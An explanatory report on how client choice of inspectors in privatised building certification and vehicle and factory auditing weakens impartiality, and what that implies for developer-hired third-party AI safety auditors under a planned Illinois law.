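# Lessons from privatized building inspection for third-party AI safety certification markets

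## What is third-party certification, and what changes when the inspected party hires the certifier?

Third-party certification is a formal statement by someone independent of the maker that a product, building or organisation meets stated requirements. Governments rely on it when the people who bear a risk cannot do the inspection themselves. In several countries, builders choose and pay the private firms that certify their buildings, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are beginning to hire outside auditors in much the same way.

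In New South Wales, Australia, a developer who builds a block of flats needs an occupation certificate from a certifier before anyone moves in. Building Commission NSW's *Information about registered certifiers* (2025), a sheet that must accompany every contract for certification work, sets out the rules. The developer chooses the certifier, signs a contract and pays the fee before the certification work begins. The certifier visits the site at set stages of construction and, at the end, issues or refuses the certificate.

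The certifier may be the local council, a private building surveyor or a certification company. According to Service NSW's *About principal certifiers*, the builder may not appoint the certifier or influence the choice. This rule helps a family who have hired a builder for their house, but it does less for the future residents of a block of flats, where the developer acts as the owner during planning and construction, as the Australian law firm Holding Redlich points out.

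A private certifier is a person or firm with legal authority to approve building plans or certify building work. Under New South Wales law, the certifier is a public official and does not work for the developer. Building Commission NSW tells applicants that certifiers must act impartially and in the public interest, even against the interests of the person paying, and that the fee pays for an assessment and does not guarantee a certificate. Anyone who tries to bribe or influence a certifier risks a fine of up to 110,000 Australian dollars, two years in prison, or both. But an applicant who remains unhappy with a certifier can replace them, according to the NSW Government's *What certifiers do*. This arrangement, in which the inspected party selects its own inspector, is called client choice. The alternative is independent assignment, in which a public body or a fixed rule determines who inspects.

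The New South Wales parliament passed a new building law on 4 August 2026 and left its start date to a later proclamation (Glynn, 2026, *NSW Building Bill 2026 passes Parliament*). The law will rename the occupation certificate a "completion approval" and the certifier an "approval authority". Pinsent Masons (2026), an international law firm, regards the changes as more form than substance, and developers will still need a sign-off before people occupy a new building.

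### First, second and third parties

The standard definitions come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrotechnical counterpart. In a first-party check, the provider examines its own work, as when a developer's site manager inspects the building. In a second-party check, the examiner has a user's interest in what is being examined, as when a buyer sends a surveyor. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no such interest.

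ISO counts work by an external firm as first-party if the firm acts on the provider's behalf and under its control, and gives the example of a consultant who runs a company's internal audits. A check can qualify as third-party even if the provider signs the contract and pays the bill, so long as the provider does not control the checker. Council inspectors fit the scheme awkwardly because the standard lists regulators who protect consumers and the public among the representatives of user interests, which would make a council a second party. But in everyday usage, people treat both the council and the private certifier as outsiders.

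ISO's distinction between independence and impartiality matters more for client choice. Independence is freedom from another's control or authority, while impartiality is objectivity about the outcome, which can mean freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. A certification firm that shares no owners, managers or staff with a developer may well be independent, but it may still have an interest in how the inspection turns out, because the developer will soon choose a certifier for the next building.

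### Inspection, audit, certification and accreditation

"Inspection" and "audit" are often used interchangeably, but they refer to different activities. An inspector examines the thing itself and determines whether it conforms to detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, to general ones. An auditor gathers information and objectively evaluates how far it shows that requirements are met, and those requirements must be defined before the audit begins. Auditors often look at management systems and processes. For example, an inspector measures the gap beneath a fire door, while an auditor asks how the company buys, fits and checks its fire doors, and reads the records.

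Certification may follow an audit. A third party reviews the evidence, decides whether it shows that the requirements are met, and, if it does, issues a document saying so. When a provider issues such a document about its own work, it is called a "declaration". ISO notes that either statement conveys assurance but does not by itself give anyone a contractual or other legal guarantee. An audit can also end without a certificate, in a report that describes where an organisation complied and where it fell short.

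The American National Standards Institute's guide *U.S. Conformity Assessment System* defines accreditation as an independent body's statement that a certifier, inspection body or laboratory meets the relevant requirements and is competent to do particular work. Accreditation bodies follow a separate international standard, and their peers may review them. Accreditation can be voluntary. For example, a laboratory may seek it to reassure clients or gain an edge over competitors.

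An occupation certificate is a certification based on inspections, and it covers less than a buyer might assume. In New South Wales, it means that the work is suitable for occupation, matches the approved plans and meets the conditions of the approval. Some of the building work may still be unfinished, and the certifier does not confirm that the builder has met every term of the building contract.

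In England, checking plans and building work against the building regulations is called building control, and its role is similarly limited. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up after the public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, stresses that building control does not guarantee the quality of all construction work or find every defect. Clients, designers and contractors are legally responsible for complying with the regulations, but the panel says many of them treat building control as the main assurance that a building is sound.

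### Why buyers and neighbours cannot judge the work

When a plumber cuts a hole for a pipe in the wall between two flats, someone has to seal the gap around the pipe so that fire and smoke cannot pass. Once a plasterer closes up the wall, a buyer cannot see whether the gap was sealed. An open gap may never matter, or it may let a fire spread fifteen years later.

Later construction covers much of what makes a building safe. The Building Control Independent Panel lists foundations, drainage, key structural points and fire protection among the stages at which inspection is predictably critical. It heard of standard houses and extensions that inspectors had visited only at completion, too late to detect structural defects. Under the New South Wales rules, a certifier who misses a mandatory inspection may have to refuse the occupation certificate, presumably because a later visit cannot check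 work that concrete or plasterboard now covers.

Buyers usually arrive too late to hire their own expert. Holding Redlich observes that the eventual owners of flats have no representative during construction and generally lack the expertise to assess the building's quality. The developer has both access and expertise, but will have sold most of the flats before many of the defects appear.

Economists call a purchase a "credence good" if the buyer cannot judge its quality even afterwards. This also hurts honest sellers. A developer who spends more on fire sealing will struggle to charge more for the flats, because a careless competitor can make the same promise at lower cost. A reliable certificate eases the problem by letting buyers trust an inspection they did not see. But the certificate is itself a credence good, because buyers cannot observe how carefully the certifier looked, and a thorough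 inspection and a cursory one may produce the same certificate.

Many of the people at risk from an unsafe building, including tenants, visitors, firefighters and neighbours, have no contract with the developer or the certifier and had no say in choosing the certifier. The Building Control Independent Panel warns that investors, insurers and the government also face significant costs when problems come to light in buildings that were not regulated effectively.

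AI raises the same difficulty. From 1 January 2028, the Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require each large frontier developer to retain a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's safety requirements, and the developer will choose the auditor. The Act defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and counts it as large if it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that users, investors, insurers and policymakers bear risks from these systems that they have little ability to scrutinise, partly because many of the details are legitimately confidential. Most outside checking that draws on confidential material now comes from evaluators, organisations that test models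 or review risk reports, usually by agreement with the developer and without power to certify or stop anything.

### Five questions about any inspection regime

Regimes labelled "third party" can differ in who selects the inspector, who pays, who receives the findings, who can stop the work, and who checks the inspector. The table compares a council inspector in England, a private certifier in New South Wales and an AI auditor under the Illinois Act on these five points. The English column describes most building work, but for higher-risk buildings, such as tall blocks of flats, the national Building Safety Regulator does the job and the builder cannot choose the inspector.

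| | Municipal inspector (England) | Private certifier (New South Wales) | AI auditor (Illinois, from 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the inspector? | The council, once the builder has opted for the council over a private firm | The applicant; for flats, usually the developer | The AI developer |
| Who pays? | The builder, through regulated fees, with some general council funding | The applicant, in advance | The AI developer, but the fee may not depend on the result |
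| Who receives the findings? | The council, which also enforces the rules | The applicant or builder; the council too, if a breach persists | The AI developer in full; the public and state officials with redactions |
| Who can stop the work? | The council, by stop notice | The certifier can refuse the certificate; the council may take further action | Nobody, on the strength of the audit alone |
| Who checks the inspector? | The Building Safety Regulator | Building Commission NSW | The Act names no supervisory body |

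Money from the inspected party reaches the inspector in all three columns, so payment alone does not distinguish client choice from the other arrangements. Still, a council that charges a builder a regulated fee is in a different position from a firm that had to compete for the builder's business. The larger change is that the developer selects the certifier, and so can compare firms beforehand, hire a different one for the next project and, in New South Wales, replace the certifier on the current one. The contrast is somewhat weaker in England, where a builder can choose a private firm over the council. The Building Control Independent Panel found that some councils feel pressure to run a commercial, client-based service in response.

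Letting the client choose the certifier also tends to separate the person who finds a defect from the person who can act on it. An English council inspector works for the body that issues stop notices. A certifier in New South Wales who finds a breach must issue a written direction to fix it and, if nobody does, notify the council, which decides whether to take further action. The certifier still has strong leverage, because the developer cannot lawfully let people occupy the building without the certificate.

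The AI auditor has no such power, because the developer does not need a favourable audit before it releases a model. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Enforcement rests with the Attorney General, who can sue if a developer skips the audit or breaks its own published safety framework. The civil penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

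Supervision of the inspector varies just as widely. Building Commission NSW keeps a public register of certifiers' insurance and disciplinary history. The new state law will also raise the maximum penalty for certifiers who breach the conflict-of-interest rules from 33,000 to 1.1 million Australian dollars, according to the law firm Piper Alderman. The Illinois General Assembly chose lighter supervision. It requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and makes the auditor disclose any conflicts of interest among its staff, but it created no licence or register for auditors.

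Legislators who continue to let clients choose their inspectors therefore rely on duties, disclosure and penalties to keep those inspectors impartial. The Building Control Independent Panel doubts that such protections can be enough, because it considers letting the inspected party choose its regulator incompatible with impartial decisions, however conscientious the inspectors are.

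## Why did governments let builders choose private inspectors?

Governments let builders choose private inspectors mostly because public inspection was working badly. Jeroen van der Heijden's *Building regulatory enforcement regimes* (2009), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, records many of the complaints. He interviewed 56 people in Australia and 47 in Canada, including council officials, private inspectors, architects and builders, most of whom had worked both before and after the change.

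### The case against the municipal monopoly

The Australians remembered council departments as slow, cumbersome and sometimes dictatorial, and builders who disliked the service had no alternative. A Queensland certifier described developers who had booked machinery and materials for a fixed start date and could lose tens of thousands of dollars for each day of delay. A private firm could earn more by working faster, but a council inspector on a fixed salary could not.

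Councils also lacked specialists. A small municipal team has to check everything from house extensions to hospitals, so it tends to employ generalists, while a private firm can specialize. One certifier in Victoria could easily have checked a hospital but would probably have struggled with a house, and thought a council inspector would have the opposite problem. If that is typical, a builder who can choose an inspector specializing in that type of building should get a more thorough inspection as well as a quicker one.

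Disasters in the Netherlands gave critics of public inspection much stronger evidence. In 2000 a fireworks factory exploded in Enschede and killed 22 people, and a fire in a Volendam pub that New Year's Eve killed 14. Three years later a balcony fell from a new block of flats in Maastricht and crushed a couple on the balcony below. The municipality's assessment reports were missing. After years of investigation, investigators blamed several parties, but Dutch law protected the municipality from liability for its part. Government inquiries into such incidents concluded that municipal departments could not enforce the building rules well enough to ensure safety.

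Councils can have conflicts of interest too. An English council that builds or renovates housing may also check the work. The Building Control Independent Panel calls this an inherent conflict and points to the Grenfell inquiry's findings about the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea. An outside firm might find it easier than the council's own staff to object to a council project.

Supporters also argued that private inspection would save public money. Councils keep inspectors on the payroll whether or not anyone is building, and they often cover part of the cost from general taxation. If builders paid private firms the full price of inspection, taxpayers would no longer subsidise it, and councils could handle a construction boom without hiring permanent staff.

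### When the openings came

Vancouver used private inspectors before England, which is often treated as the pioneer. In 1981, when the city was short of inspectors and the industry was pressing for faster permits, it began letting architects and engineers with extra training check complex buildings on its behalf.

England's Building Act 1984 allowed private firms, which it called approved inspectors, to do most building control work. According to the Building Control Independent Panel, the government wanted more efficiency and more choice, with councils kept as the backstop and enforcer. At first there was little choice, because in 1986 the government designated the National House Building Council, which sells warranties on new homes, as the only approved inspector. Others could join only when a wider register opened in 1997, after the industry complained about the monopoly. The dispute over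 how competition among private inspectors affected safety came later.

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 created private building certifiers, whose market collapsed about a decade later. Victoria was the first Australian state to allow private certification, through its Building Act 1993, which took effect in 1994. The change was easier because some Australian councils had already begun to accept private surveyors' assessments informally. The federal government's National Competition Policy, which aimed to remove public bodies' special commercial advantages, then encouraged other states to follow.

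New South Wales amended its planning law in 1997 to let private certifiers compete with councils from July 1998. Michael Lambert, who reviewed the state's certification law for its government in 2015, describes an earlier change in his *Submission to the Legislative Council Public Accountability Committee* (2019). Architects had traditionally overseen quality with the help of a clerk of works, who inspected the job regularly. In the 1980s, contracts that put the builder in charge of both design and construction displaced this arrangement. Private certifiers, who visit only at set stages, started work after those regular inspections had ended.

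### What the evidence shows on speed, cost and skill

Builders preferred private inspectors, usually for their speed and availability. Van der Heijden's interviewees estimated that private certifiers handled about 70% of applications in South Australia, about 75% of permits in Victoria, and 60 to 80% of the work in New South Wales and Queensland. In Vancouver, private professionals assessed roughly 90% of complex projects. This preference isn't evidence that the buildings were better, since a builder might also prefer an inspector who asks for less.

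The clearest figure on speed comes from Vancouver, which promised a permit within a week once a private professional had shown that the plans complied, compared with up to twelve weeks by the ordinary route. Some interviewees said permits often took longer than a week while officials and designers sorted out remaining problems. Private assessment generally cost more than the city's own, but applicants thought the time saved was worth it. The city could cut its permit fee by 40% for those who used the scheme, but it often did not, because its staff still had to spend time on the private assessor's work.

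Few better statistics exist. Van der Heijden looked for records of processing times, permits issued and disciplinary action in both countries and found "little to no records". He relied instead on accounts from the people involved, many of whom had a stake in the answer. In a later article, *Privatisation of building code enforcement*, he cautions that his findings are the aggregated opinions of the people he interviewed.

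The evidence is weakest on safety. Van der Heijden rated all five Australian systems he studied as more effective than the purely public ones they replaced, yet in South Australia and Victoria he found little agreement on whether compliance with the building rules had changed. Most of his Vancouver interviewees believed that compliance had improved, but nobody could offer proof. The gain from specialisation is plausible, but his data cannot separate it from other changes at about the same time, such as new training for designers.

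The savings for taxpayers are doubtful too. In South Australia, the law fixed what councils could charge, and the fee for a small job often did not cover the cost of assessing it. Councils had made up the loss on large projects. Private certifiers could set their own prices, and they undercut councils on large projects while charging more for small ones. This left councils with small jobs such as house extensions and fewer profitable projects to fund them, so general taxes covered the shortfall. Councils also lost trained staff to firms that offered better terms, which means some of the new private capacity came from the public sector. One municipal official called councils "the breeding grounds of cadets". However, some interviewees thought competition had pushed councils to give builders better service.

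### Competitors or helpers?

Private firms can inspect buildings without competing with councils. The two compete for the same applicants in most of the Australian systems, but van der Heijden found that they mostly complement each other in Canada.

Vancouver uses private professionals for complex buildings and leaves most simple ones to city staff. The applicant chooses the professional, who may be the building's own architect or engineer, which looks like a serious conflict of interest. The city checks the professional's work on every project and issues the permits itself, and professional associations can discipline their members. Several interviewees credited this double oversight with keeping the professionals honest. However, city officials end up repeating some of the work, so the city loses some of the efficiency it hoped to gain.

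Ontario first planned to let applicants hire their own private inspectors. Municipal officials objected, and a representative of their association compared the idea to a fox looking after the henhouse. The province changed the rules so that only municipalities could hire the firms. Hardly any did, and some interviewees knew of only one, a small municipality. Officials feared losing their jobs, and municipalities worried about being sued over a private inspector's mistakes. The firms also had trouble getting insurance, because insurers wanted to know what work they would be doing, and they couldn't get work until they were insured. Ontario's experience is therefore a poor test of whether private inspection works when the builder doesn't choose the inspector.

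Alberta used private agencies to reach places where enforcement had been weak or missing. A municipality can run its own inspections or contract them out. If it declines responsibility, applicants choose from a list of agencies that have agreements with a provincial safety council. Interviewees thought compliance had probably improved in small and remote communities, which makes this one of the better examples of private firms adding capacity. One municipal official said, however, that city inspectors often visited a house sixteen or seventeen times, while private inspectors might come five or six times. The official was describing a competitor, but others also complained that agencies skipped unpaid repeat visits. The market had also shrunk to a few large agencies, and a provincial official wondered what the government would do if they closed.

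In *Smart privatization*, van der Heijden (2010) compared the systems and concluded that gains grew as private inspectors took on more of the technical assessment, up to a threshold beyond which more privatisation brought no further improvement. Queensland seems to have crossed that threshold by making certifiers responsible for prosecuting offenders at their own expense. Certifiers responded by writing exit clauses into their contracts, which left councils with the difficult cases. Van der Heijden also found that competition between public and private inspectors tended to give small customers worse service, and that accountability weakened in most of the systems he studied.

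### The Dutch system, layer by layer

Governments are still adopting this policy. The Dutch Quality Assurance Act for building took effect on 1 January 2024 and moved technical checks of low-risk buildings, mainly ordinary houses and simple business premises, from municipalities to private firms. The act puts three layers between the state and the building site.

A public body known by its Dutch initials, TloKB, is at the top. It admits "instruments", which are written methods for checking that a building meets the technical rules, but does not approve buildings itself. Each instrument has an owner, who allows private firms called quality assurers to use it and supervises how they do so. The client hires an assurer, who draws up a plan based on the project's risks and checks the work during construction. At the end, the assurer either declares that the building complies or reports a breach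 to the municipality, which keeps its enforcement powers.

The design is meant to get the benefits of a market without letting each firm decide what counts as an adequate check. It also makes the public body rely heavily on method owners to notice careless assurers. In 2023 the public body admitted a method whose owner also worked as an assurer within the same legal entity, and so was in effect supervising itself. In June 2026 the Dutch housing minister told parliament that the government would change the rules to forbid this (Minister van Volkshuisvesting en Ruimtelijke Ordening, 2026).

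The minister was reporting on the official interim evaluation, *Monitorings- en (tussen) evaluatierapportage 2025 Wet Kwaliteitsborging voor het bouwen* (2026), by the engineering consultancy Arcadis. Builders registered 5,118 projects under the Act in 2025, up from 1,146 in 2024, and there were enough assurers for them. The share of projects without recorded breaches had risen. Arcadis also saw signs that the new system made defects more visible than the old one had. Contractors who build houses in series reported better control of their work, while those who build one-off houses complained of extra paperwork. But Arcadis could not yet find a structural improvement in building quality.

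Municipalities and fire services told the evaluators that assurers visited sites too rarely. Arcadis warned that differences in how often assurers inspected and how much they knew raised the risk of a "race to the bottom", and recommended a minimum number of site visits and compulsory checks of structure and fire safety. The minister declined for the time being, arguing that fixed checklists conflict with inspection based on each project's risks. The public body had found no structural shortage of site checks. By the time its own staff visited projects, many of them unfinished, assurers had been there an average of 2.4 times.

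Members of the Dutch Senate pointed out in written questions that nobody had measured building quality before the Act began (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Without that baseline, it will be hard to show, even in the final evaluation due in 2027, whether private assurers do better than municipalities did. Senators also asked about the public body's own site checks, which cover 5% of projects. In December 2025 the Senate passed a motion asking the government not to extend the Act, including to renovation work.

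Enforcement exposed a different weakness in the late summer of 2026, when the public body suspended some quality assurers and projects that depended on them risked coming to a halt. Members of parliament cited press reports with very different totals for the projects at risk. *De gevolgen van de schorsing van kwaliteitsborgers voor bouwprojecten* (Flach, 2026) gives up to 300, while *Bouwprojecten die door de schorsing van kwaliteitsborgers dreigen stil te vallen* (Van Asten, 2026) gives about 1,300. In *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Van Asten over bouwprojecten* (Boekholt-O'Sullivan, 2026), the minister acknowledged that suspending an assurer can have serious consequences for work already under way. A regulator has a reason to hesitate if it can punish an inspector only by disrupting the projects of the inspector's clients.

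### Private providers and special inspectors in the United States

Florida is one of the American states that took up the argument about delay. Since 2002, it has let a building's owner, or the contractor with the owner's written permission, hire and pay a "private provider", typically a licensed engineer or architect, to review the plans, carry out the inspections or both. Providers may not inspect buildings that their own firm designed or built. The local building official still issues the permit and may audit the provider's work, but construction does not have to wait for the audit. The state legislature later capped routine audits of the same provider at four a year, except for immediate threats to public safety.

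Texas passed a narrower law in 2023. It let an applicant use an outside reviewer or inspector only after the city or county had missed its legal deadline by 15 days. The outsider could be, for example, a licensed engineer or an inspector from another local government, but not the applicant or anyone whose work was under review. The outsider had to report the result to the local authority. This law addresses the complaint about slow councils more directly than Florida's does, because a city that meets its deadlines keeps the work. It provides less oversight of outsiders, though, because it set up no audit programme like Florida's.

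A separate and older American practice doesn't let the contractor choose the inspector. The International Building Code, a model code that most states and cities adopt with changes, requires "special inspections" of critical work such as structural welding, concrete and sprayed fireproofing. The owner, or an agent of the owner other than the contractor, must hire the special inspector, and the local building official must approve the firm. The inspector sends reports to the official, and these inspections supplement the municipality's own.

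The rule works well when the owner and the contractor want different things. A hospital that hires a contractor will use the building for decades, so it has good reason to pay for an inspector who finds bad welds. A company that builds houses or flats for sale is often both owner and contractor, and has much less reason to do so. The model code makes an explicit exception for this case, letting a contractor who is also the owner employ the special inspector. Removing the exception would change little, because the company could own the land through one subsidiary and build through another. That leaves the municipality's inspector as the main check that the builder did not hire, but in Florida the company can also hire a private provider to do most of that inspector's job.

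## How does competition for clients weaken an inspection?

Suppose a private certifier inspects a block of flats and finds unsealed gaps around the pipes. If the certifier refuses the certificate, the developer faces weeks of repairs and may hire someone else for the next building. If the certifier stays silent, plasterboard will probably hide the fault for years. Competition for clients makes silence more profitable. It also pushes certifiers towards quick, cheap inspections that miss such faults.

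### When honesty pays

Let p be the chance that someone discovers a false pass and punishes the certifier, and let L be what the certifier then loses in fines, damages or a revoked licence. On average, a false pass costs the certifier p times L. Let q be the chance that a true fail drives the client away, and let V be the profit the certifier would have made from that client's future work. On average, a true fail costs q times V. A certifier who cares only about money therefore gains from reporting the defect only if

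pL ≥ qV

A certifier has a financial reason to report honestly only if the expected penalty for a false pass exceeds the business it expects to lose by failing a client. In an invented example, a false pass has a 2% chance of bringing a $50,000 penalty, and an honest fail has a 40% chance of losing a client worth $30,000. The false pass then costs the certifier $1,000 on average, while the honest fail costs $12,000. For the two costs to match, the penalty would have to rise to $600,000 or the chance of punishment to 24%.

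The condition leaves out conscience and delay. Many certifiers would refuse to pass an unsealed wall for an expected gain of $11,000, and some would refuse at any price. A penalty that arrives fifteen years later, when the certifier may have retired, deters less than the same penalty next month. Also, q should include only the extra risk of losing the client because of a fail, since some clients would have left anyway.

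Competition weakens an inspection mainly by raising q, the chance that a developer who dislikes the result will switch certifiers. In a town with only one certifier, the developer cannot switch, so q is close to zero. When a second firm opens, q rises by an amount that depends on that firm's standards. A developer gains little by leaving one strict certifier for another, so each firm's temptation to be lenient depends partly on how lenient its rivals are.

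### Which reforms change which term

Most proposals for reforming inspection change one of the four terms. For the invented example, the table shows how much each term would have to change, with the other three unchanged, before an inspector would do better by reporting honestly. A back-check is a second inspection of the same work by someone else to test whether the first report was true.

| Reform | Effect | Starting value | Value at which honesty pays |
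|---|---|---|---|
| Back-checks, undercover tests | Raises p | 2% | 24% |
| Larger fines, liability, loss of licence | Raises L | $50,000 | $600,000 |
| Independent assignment, limits on replacing an inspector | Lowers q | 40% | about 3.3% |
| Limits on repeat appointments, bans on selling the client other services | Lowers V | $30,000 | $2,500 |

Because the terms multiply, several moderate changes can have the same effect as one extreme change. Halving both q and V would cut the cost of honesty from $12,000 to $3,000, and a 6% chance of punishment would then be enough.

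Penalties have a practical limit. A firm with $200,000 cannot pay a $600,000 penalty, and insurance may pay part of any claim. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, a study of vehicle inspection in Chile, doubt that a government could credibly enforce anything harsher than revoking an inspection firm's right to operate. Once penalties reach that limit, further deterrence has to come from catching more false passes.

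A rule against replacing a certifier mid-project lowers q only a little if the developer can still choose a different firm for the next project. Independent assignment lowers q more, because a displeased client can no longer give the work to another firm. Researchers have tested a version of independent assignment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

### How inspections get thinner without anyone lying

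Competition can also weaken an inspection even when every certifier is honest. In another invented example, two firms bid to certify a block of flats. One offers twelve site visits for $12,000, and the other offers five for $6,000. Both would report every defect they saw. The developer, who will sell the flats and needs only the certificate, hires the cheaper firm. After losing a few bids like this, the careful firm has to cut its visits or leave the market.

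Competition for clients weakens an inspection if clients cannot see its quality, or if they can see it but somebody else will live with the defects. Better information helps only in the first case. A family building their own house would probably pay for more visits if they understood what those visits might find, but a developer who plans to sell may understand this and still prefer the cheaper firm.

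The honest-reporting condition assumes that the inspector has found the defect, so it does not cover this problem. Heavy fines for lying would not affect a firm that truthfully reports the little it sees. Back-checks would help if the regulator also penalised inspectors for missing defects they should have found. A minimum number of visits would limit how far a firm could cut its inspections, although it could still make each visit shorter.

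A high pass rate may mean that the certifier is writing false reports or inspecting too briefly to find much. The certifier may also find a defect and mention it to the builder, but delay the formal notice to the council. Nothing in the file is false in that case, but the builder may cover the defect during the delay.

Clients can also lower standards by choosing lenient firms. Suppose half of a city's certifiers would pass a borderline fire door and the other half would fail it. If developers take 80% of their work to the lenient half, borderline doors will pass 80% of the time instead of 50%, even though no certifier has changed their judgment. The regulator would need to set clearer standards for borderline work or control which certifier gets each job, because punishing dishonesty would not help when nobody has been dishonest.

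### Measuring leniency in vehicle tests

Leniency is hard to measure in building inspection because few people open up a finished wall to check whether the certificate was accurate. Vehicle emissions tests are easier to study because garages perform the same test millions of times and officials can retest similar cars. In many American states, the owner chooses a private garage, which often sells repairs too.

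Thomas Hubbard's *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (1998) compares inspections by California's private garages with the state's own roadside tests of about 2,500 randomly chosen vehicles a year, which had no consequences for the driver. Allowing for differences between the vehicles, private inspectors' actions cut the share that failed from about 40% to about 20%, according to the summary in Hubbard (2001), *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*. However, newer cars that dealers inspected while a warranty covered emission repairs were no less likely to fail than in the state's tests, which suggests that inspectors were lenient when the customer would have to pay for the repair.

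The later study comes close to measuring q. Hubbard followed customers of 29 neighbouring firms in Fresno by matching about a third of 7,519 inspections from 1992 to the same vehicle's inspection in 1990. Among customers who used one of these firms both times, the estimated chance of returning to the same firm was 70% after a pass and 54% after a fail. That puts q at about 16 percentage points for this group, well below the 40% in the invented example. Hubbard also tested whether drivers whose cars fail tend to switch firms more anyway, and found no sign that they do.

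A garage that failed a car also lost business from other drivers. Hubbard estimated that if an independent garage failed one more car a month, it would eventually lose 5.6 inspections a month. Across all the firms, the average loss was about $98 in monthly inspection revenue and $47 in profit. These estimates rest on a model of how drivers choose among only 29 firms, so they are less reliable than the comparison of return rates. But they suggest that counting only the client who received the fail makes the qV side of the condition too small.

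Stricter standards do not necessarily produce stricter tests. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, studied what happened when a state tightened its vehicle emissions limits. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect. The number of results also dropped sharply at the legal limit, which would be surprising if inspectors were simply recording emissions.

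### What happens when a rival opens nearby

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013), the largest American study of competition among vehicle testing stations, found a small effect. It analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. About 93% of vehicles passed. Each additional rival within a fifth of a mile raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the vehicle's model, age and mileage and for the station's location. That is roughly one extra pass for every hundred cars that would otherwise fail. The researchers estimated that, over the four years, at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no station had had a rival that close.

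Stations also cluster in busy areas, where cars and drivers may differ, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs that competition itself made stations more lenient. Stations that tested only their owner's fleet, such as police cars or utility vans, had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Among ordinary stations, pass rates rose with competition for cars built before 2001, whose test was easier to manipulate, but changed little for newer cars. New stations responded to competition several times as strongly as established ones. The researchers caution that they cannot prove causation, because stations choose where to open.

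New York fixed the price of a test at about $27 in the city's metropolitan area and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not undercut one another. Fixed prices keep careful inspectors from losing work to cheaper ones, but Bennett and colleagues argue that they also leave stations to compete on test results. A station could lose far more than the test fee if a customer left. The researchers cite an estimate that servicing and repairing one popular car cost over $2,200 a year, with a typical gross margin of about half. A failed test made the owner 11% less likely to return the following year.

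In 2010 officials carried out nearly 7,000 audits, some of them undercover. These audits and customers' complaints led the state to revoke 66 stations' licences and suspend another 109. Losing a licence makes L large, but p is the risk of punishment for a single false pass. If a station falsely passed one car a week, p would be about a fiftieth of its yearly risk of punishment.

Chile offers a better test of what happens when competition begins. Many of its towns had a single inspection firm, and the government decides when another may enter. Barahona and colleagues studied 13 local markets where the government added a competitor, using more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. They compared the same vehicles at the same stations before and after the change. Overall pass rates at the existing stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The emissions pass rate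 alone rose from about 90% to 95%, so the share of cars that failed fell by about half.

Nearly all the increase came when a market went from one firm to two, and further rivals added little. This may explain the small American estimates, because most New York stations already had plenty of competitors within driving distance. When the researchers applied the New York method to Santiago, where many firms compete, they found virtually no effect either, despite other evidence of cheating there. A small effect from one more rival therefore doesn't mean a market's inspectors are honest.

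The Chilean result has weaknesses too. Only 13 markets gained a competitor, and the estimates are smaller and noisier without a separate long-term trend for each station. Air-quality data give the result some support, since fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% in markets that gained a competitor, but that figure comes from only seven such markets and loses statistical significance after two years.

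Chilean stations may not repair cars or sell parts, so the prospect of repair work cannot explain their leniency. Separating inspection from other services lowers V, but a station still gains from winning a client's next inspection. Officials made unannounced visits to each station roughly once a week. They could check the machines but could not easily see whether someone had manipulated a test. Over ten years, the ministry ended only three concessions because certificates had been issued without an inspection.

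In Barahona and colleagues' model of a town with two inspection stations, the stations would earn more if both were honest than if both were lenient, because they would share the same drivers without risking punishment. But if only one becomes lenient, it takes drivers from its rival. With one set of illustrative values, their formulas imply that the expected penalty must be at least a quarter of a station's profit on an inspection to keep it honest when its rival is honest, and at least a third when its rival is lenient. One lenient firm can therefore make a previously adequate penalty too small to keep the others honest.

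Inspections in Chile may also have become less thorough. They took about 25 minutes before the new firm arrived and about six and a half minutes (26%) less afterwards. The data do not show whether the stations became more efficient or less careful. Price-cutting cannot explain the change, because winning bids in public tenders set the fees and firms charged the maximum.

### Who pays the factory auditor

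Factory audits resemble building inspections more closely than emissions tests do, because an auditor has to search a complicated site and use judgement. The stakes can be as high. In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions.

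*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) recounts that case and then examines 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company conducted them all between 2004 and 2009, checking for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the company buying the factory's goods paid.

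The factories that paid might have been better run. To reduce that risk, Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory over time and adjusted for whether the audit was announced, how many audits the factory had already had and how well trained the auditors were. The buyers nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that they did not base the decision on a factory's record. But the study counts only the violations that auditors reported, so it cannot show exactly how many they missed.

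Auditors also reported fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before. The researchers suggest that returning auditors may grow friendly with managers or keep looking for the same problems as last time. Looking for the same problems involves no conflict of interest, and the honest-reporting condition would not predict it. Teams with more training in audit skills reported more violations, so competence matters as well as incentives.

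### Does reputation keep inspectors honest?

Defenders of private inspection can reply that an inspector's main asset is its reputation. A firm that certifies a dangerous building may lose clients for years, which adds to L without government action. If that loss is large enough, firms will police themselves.

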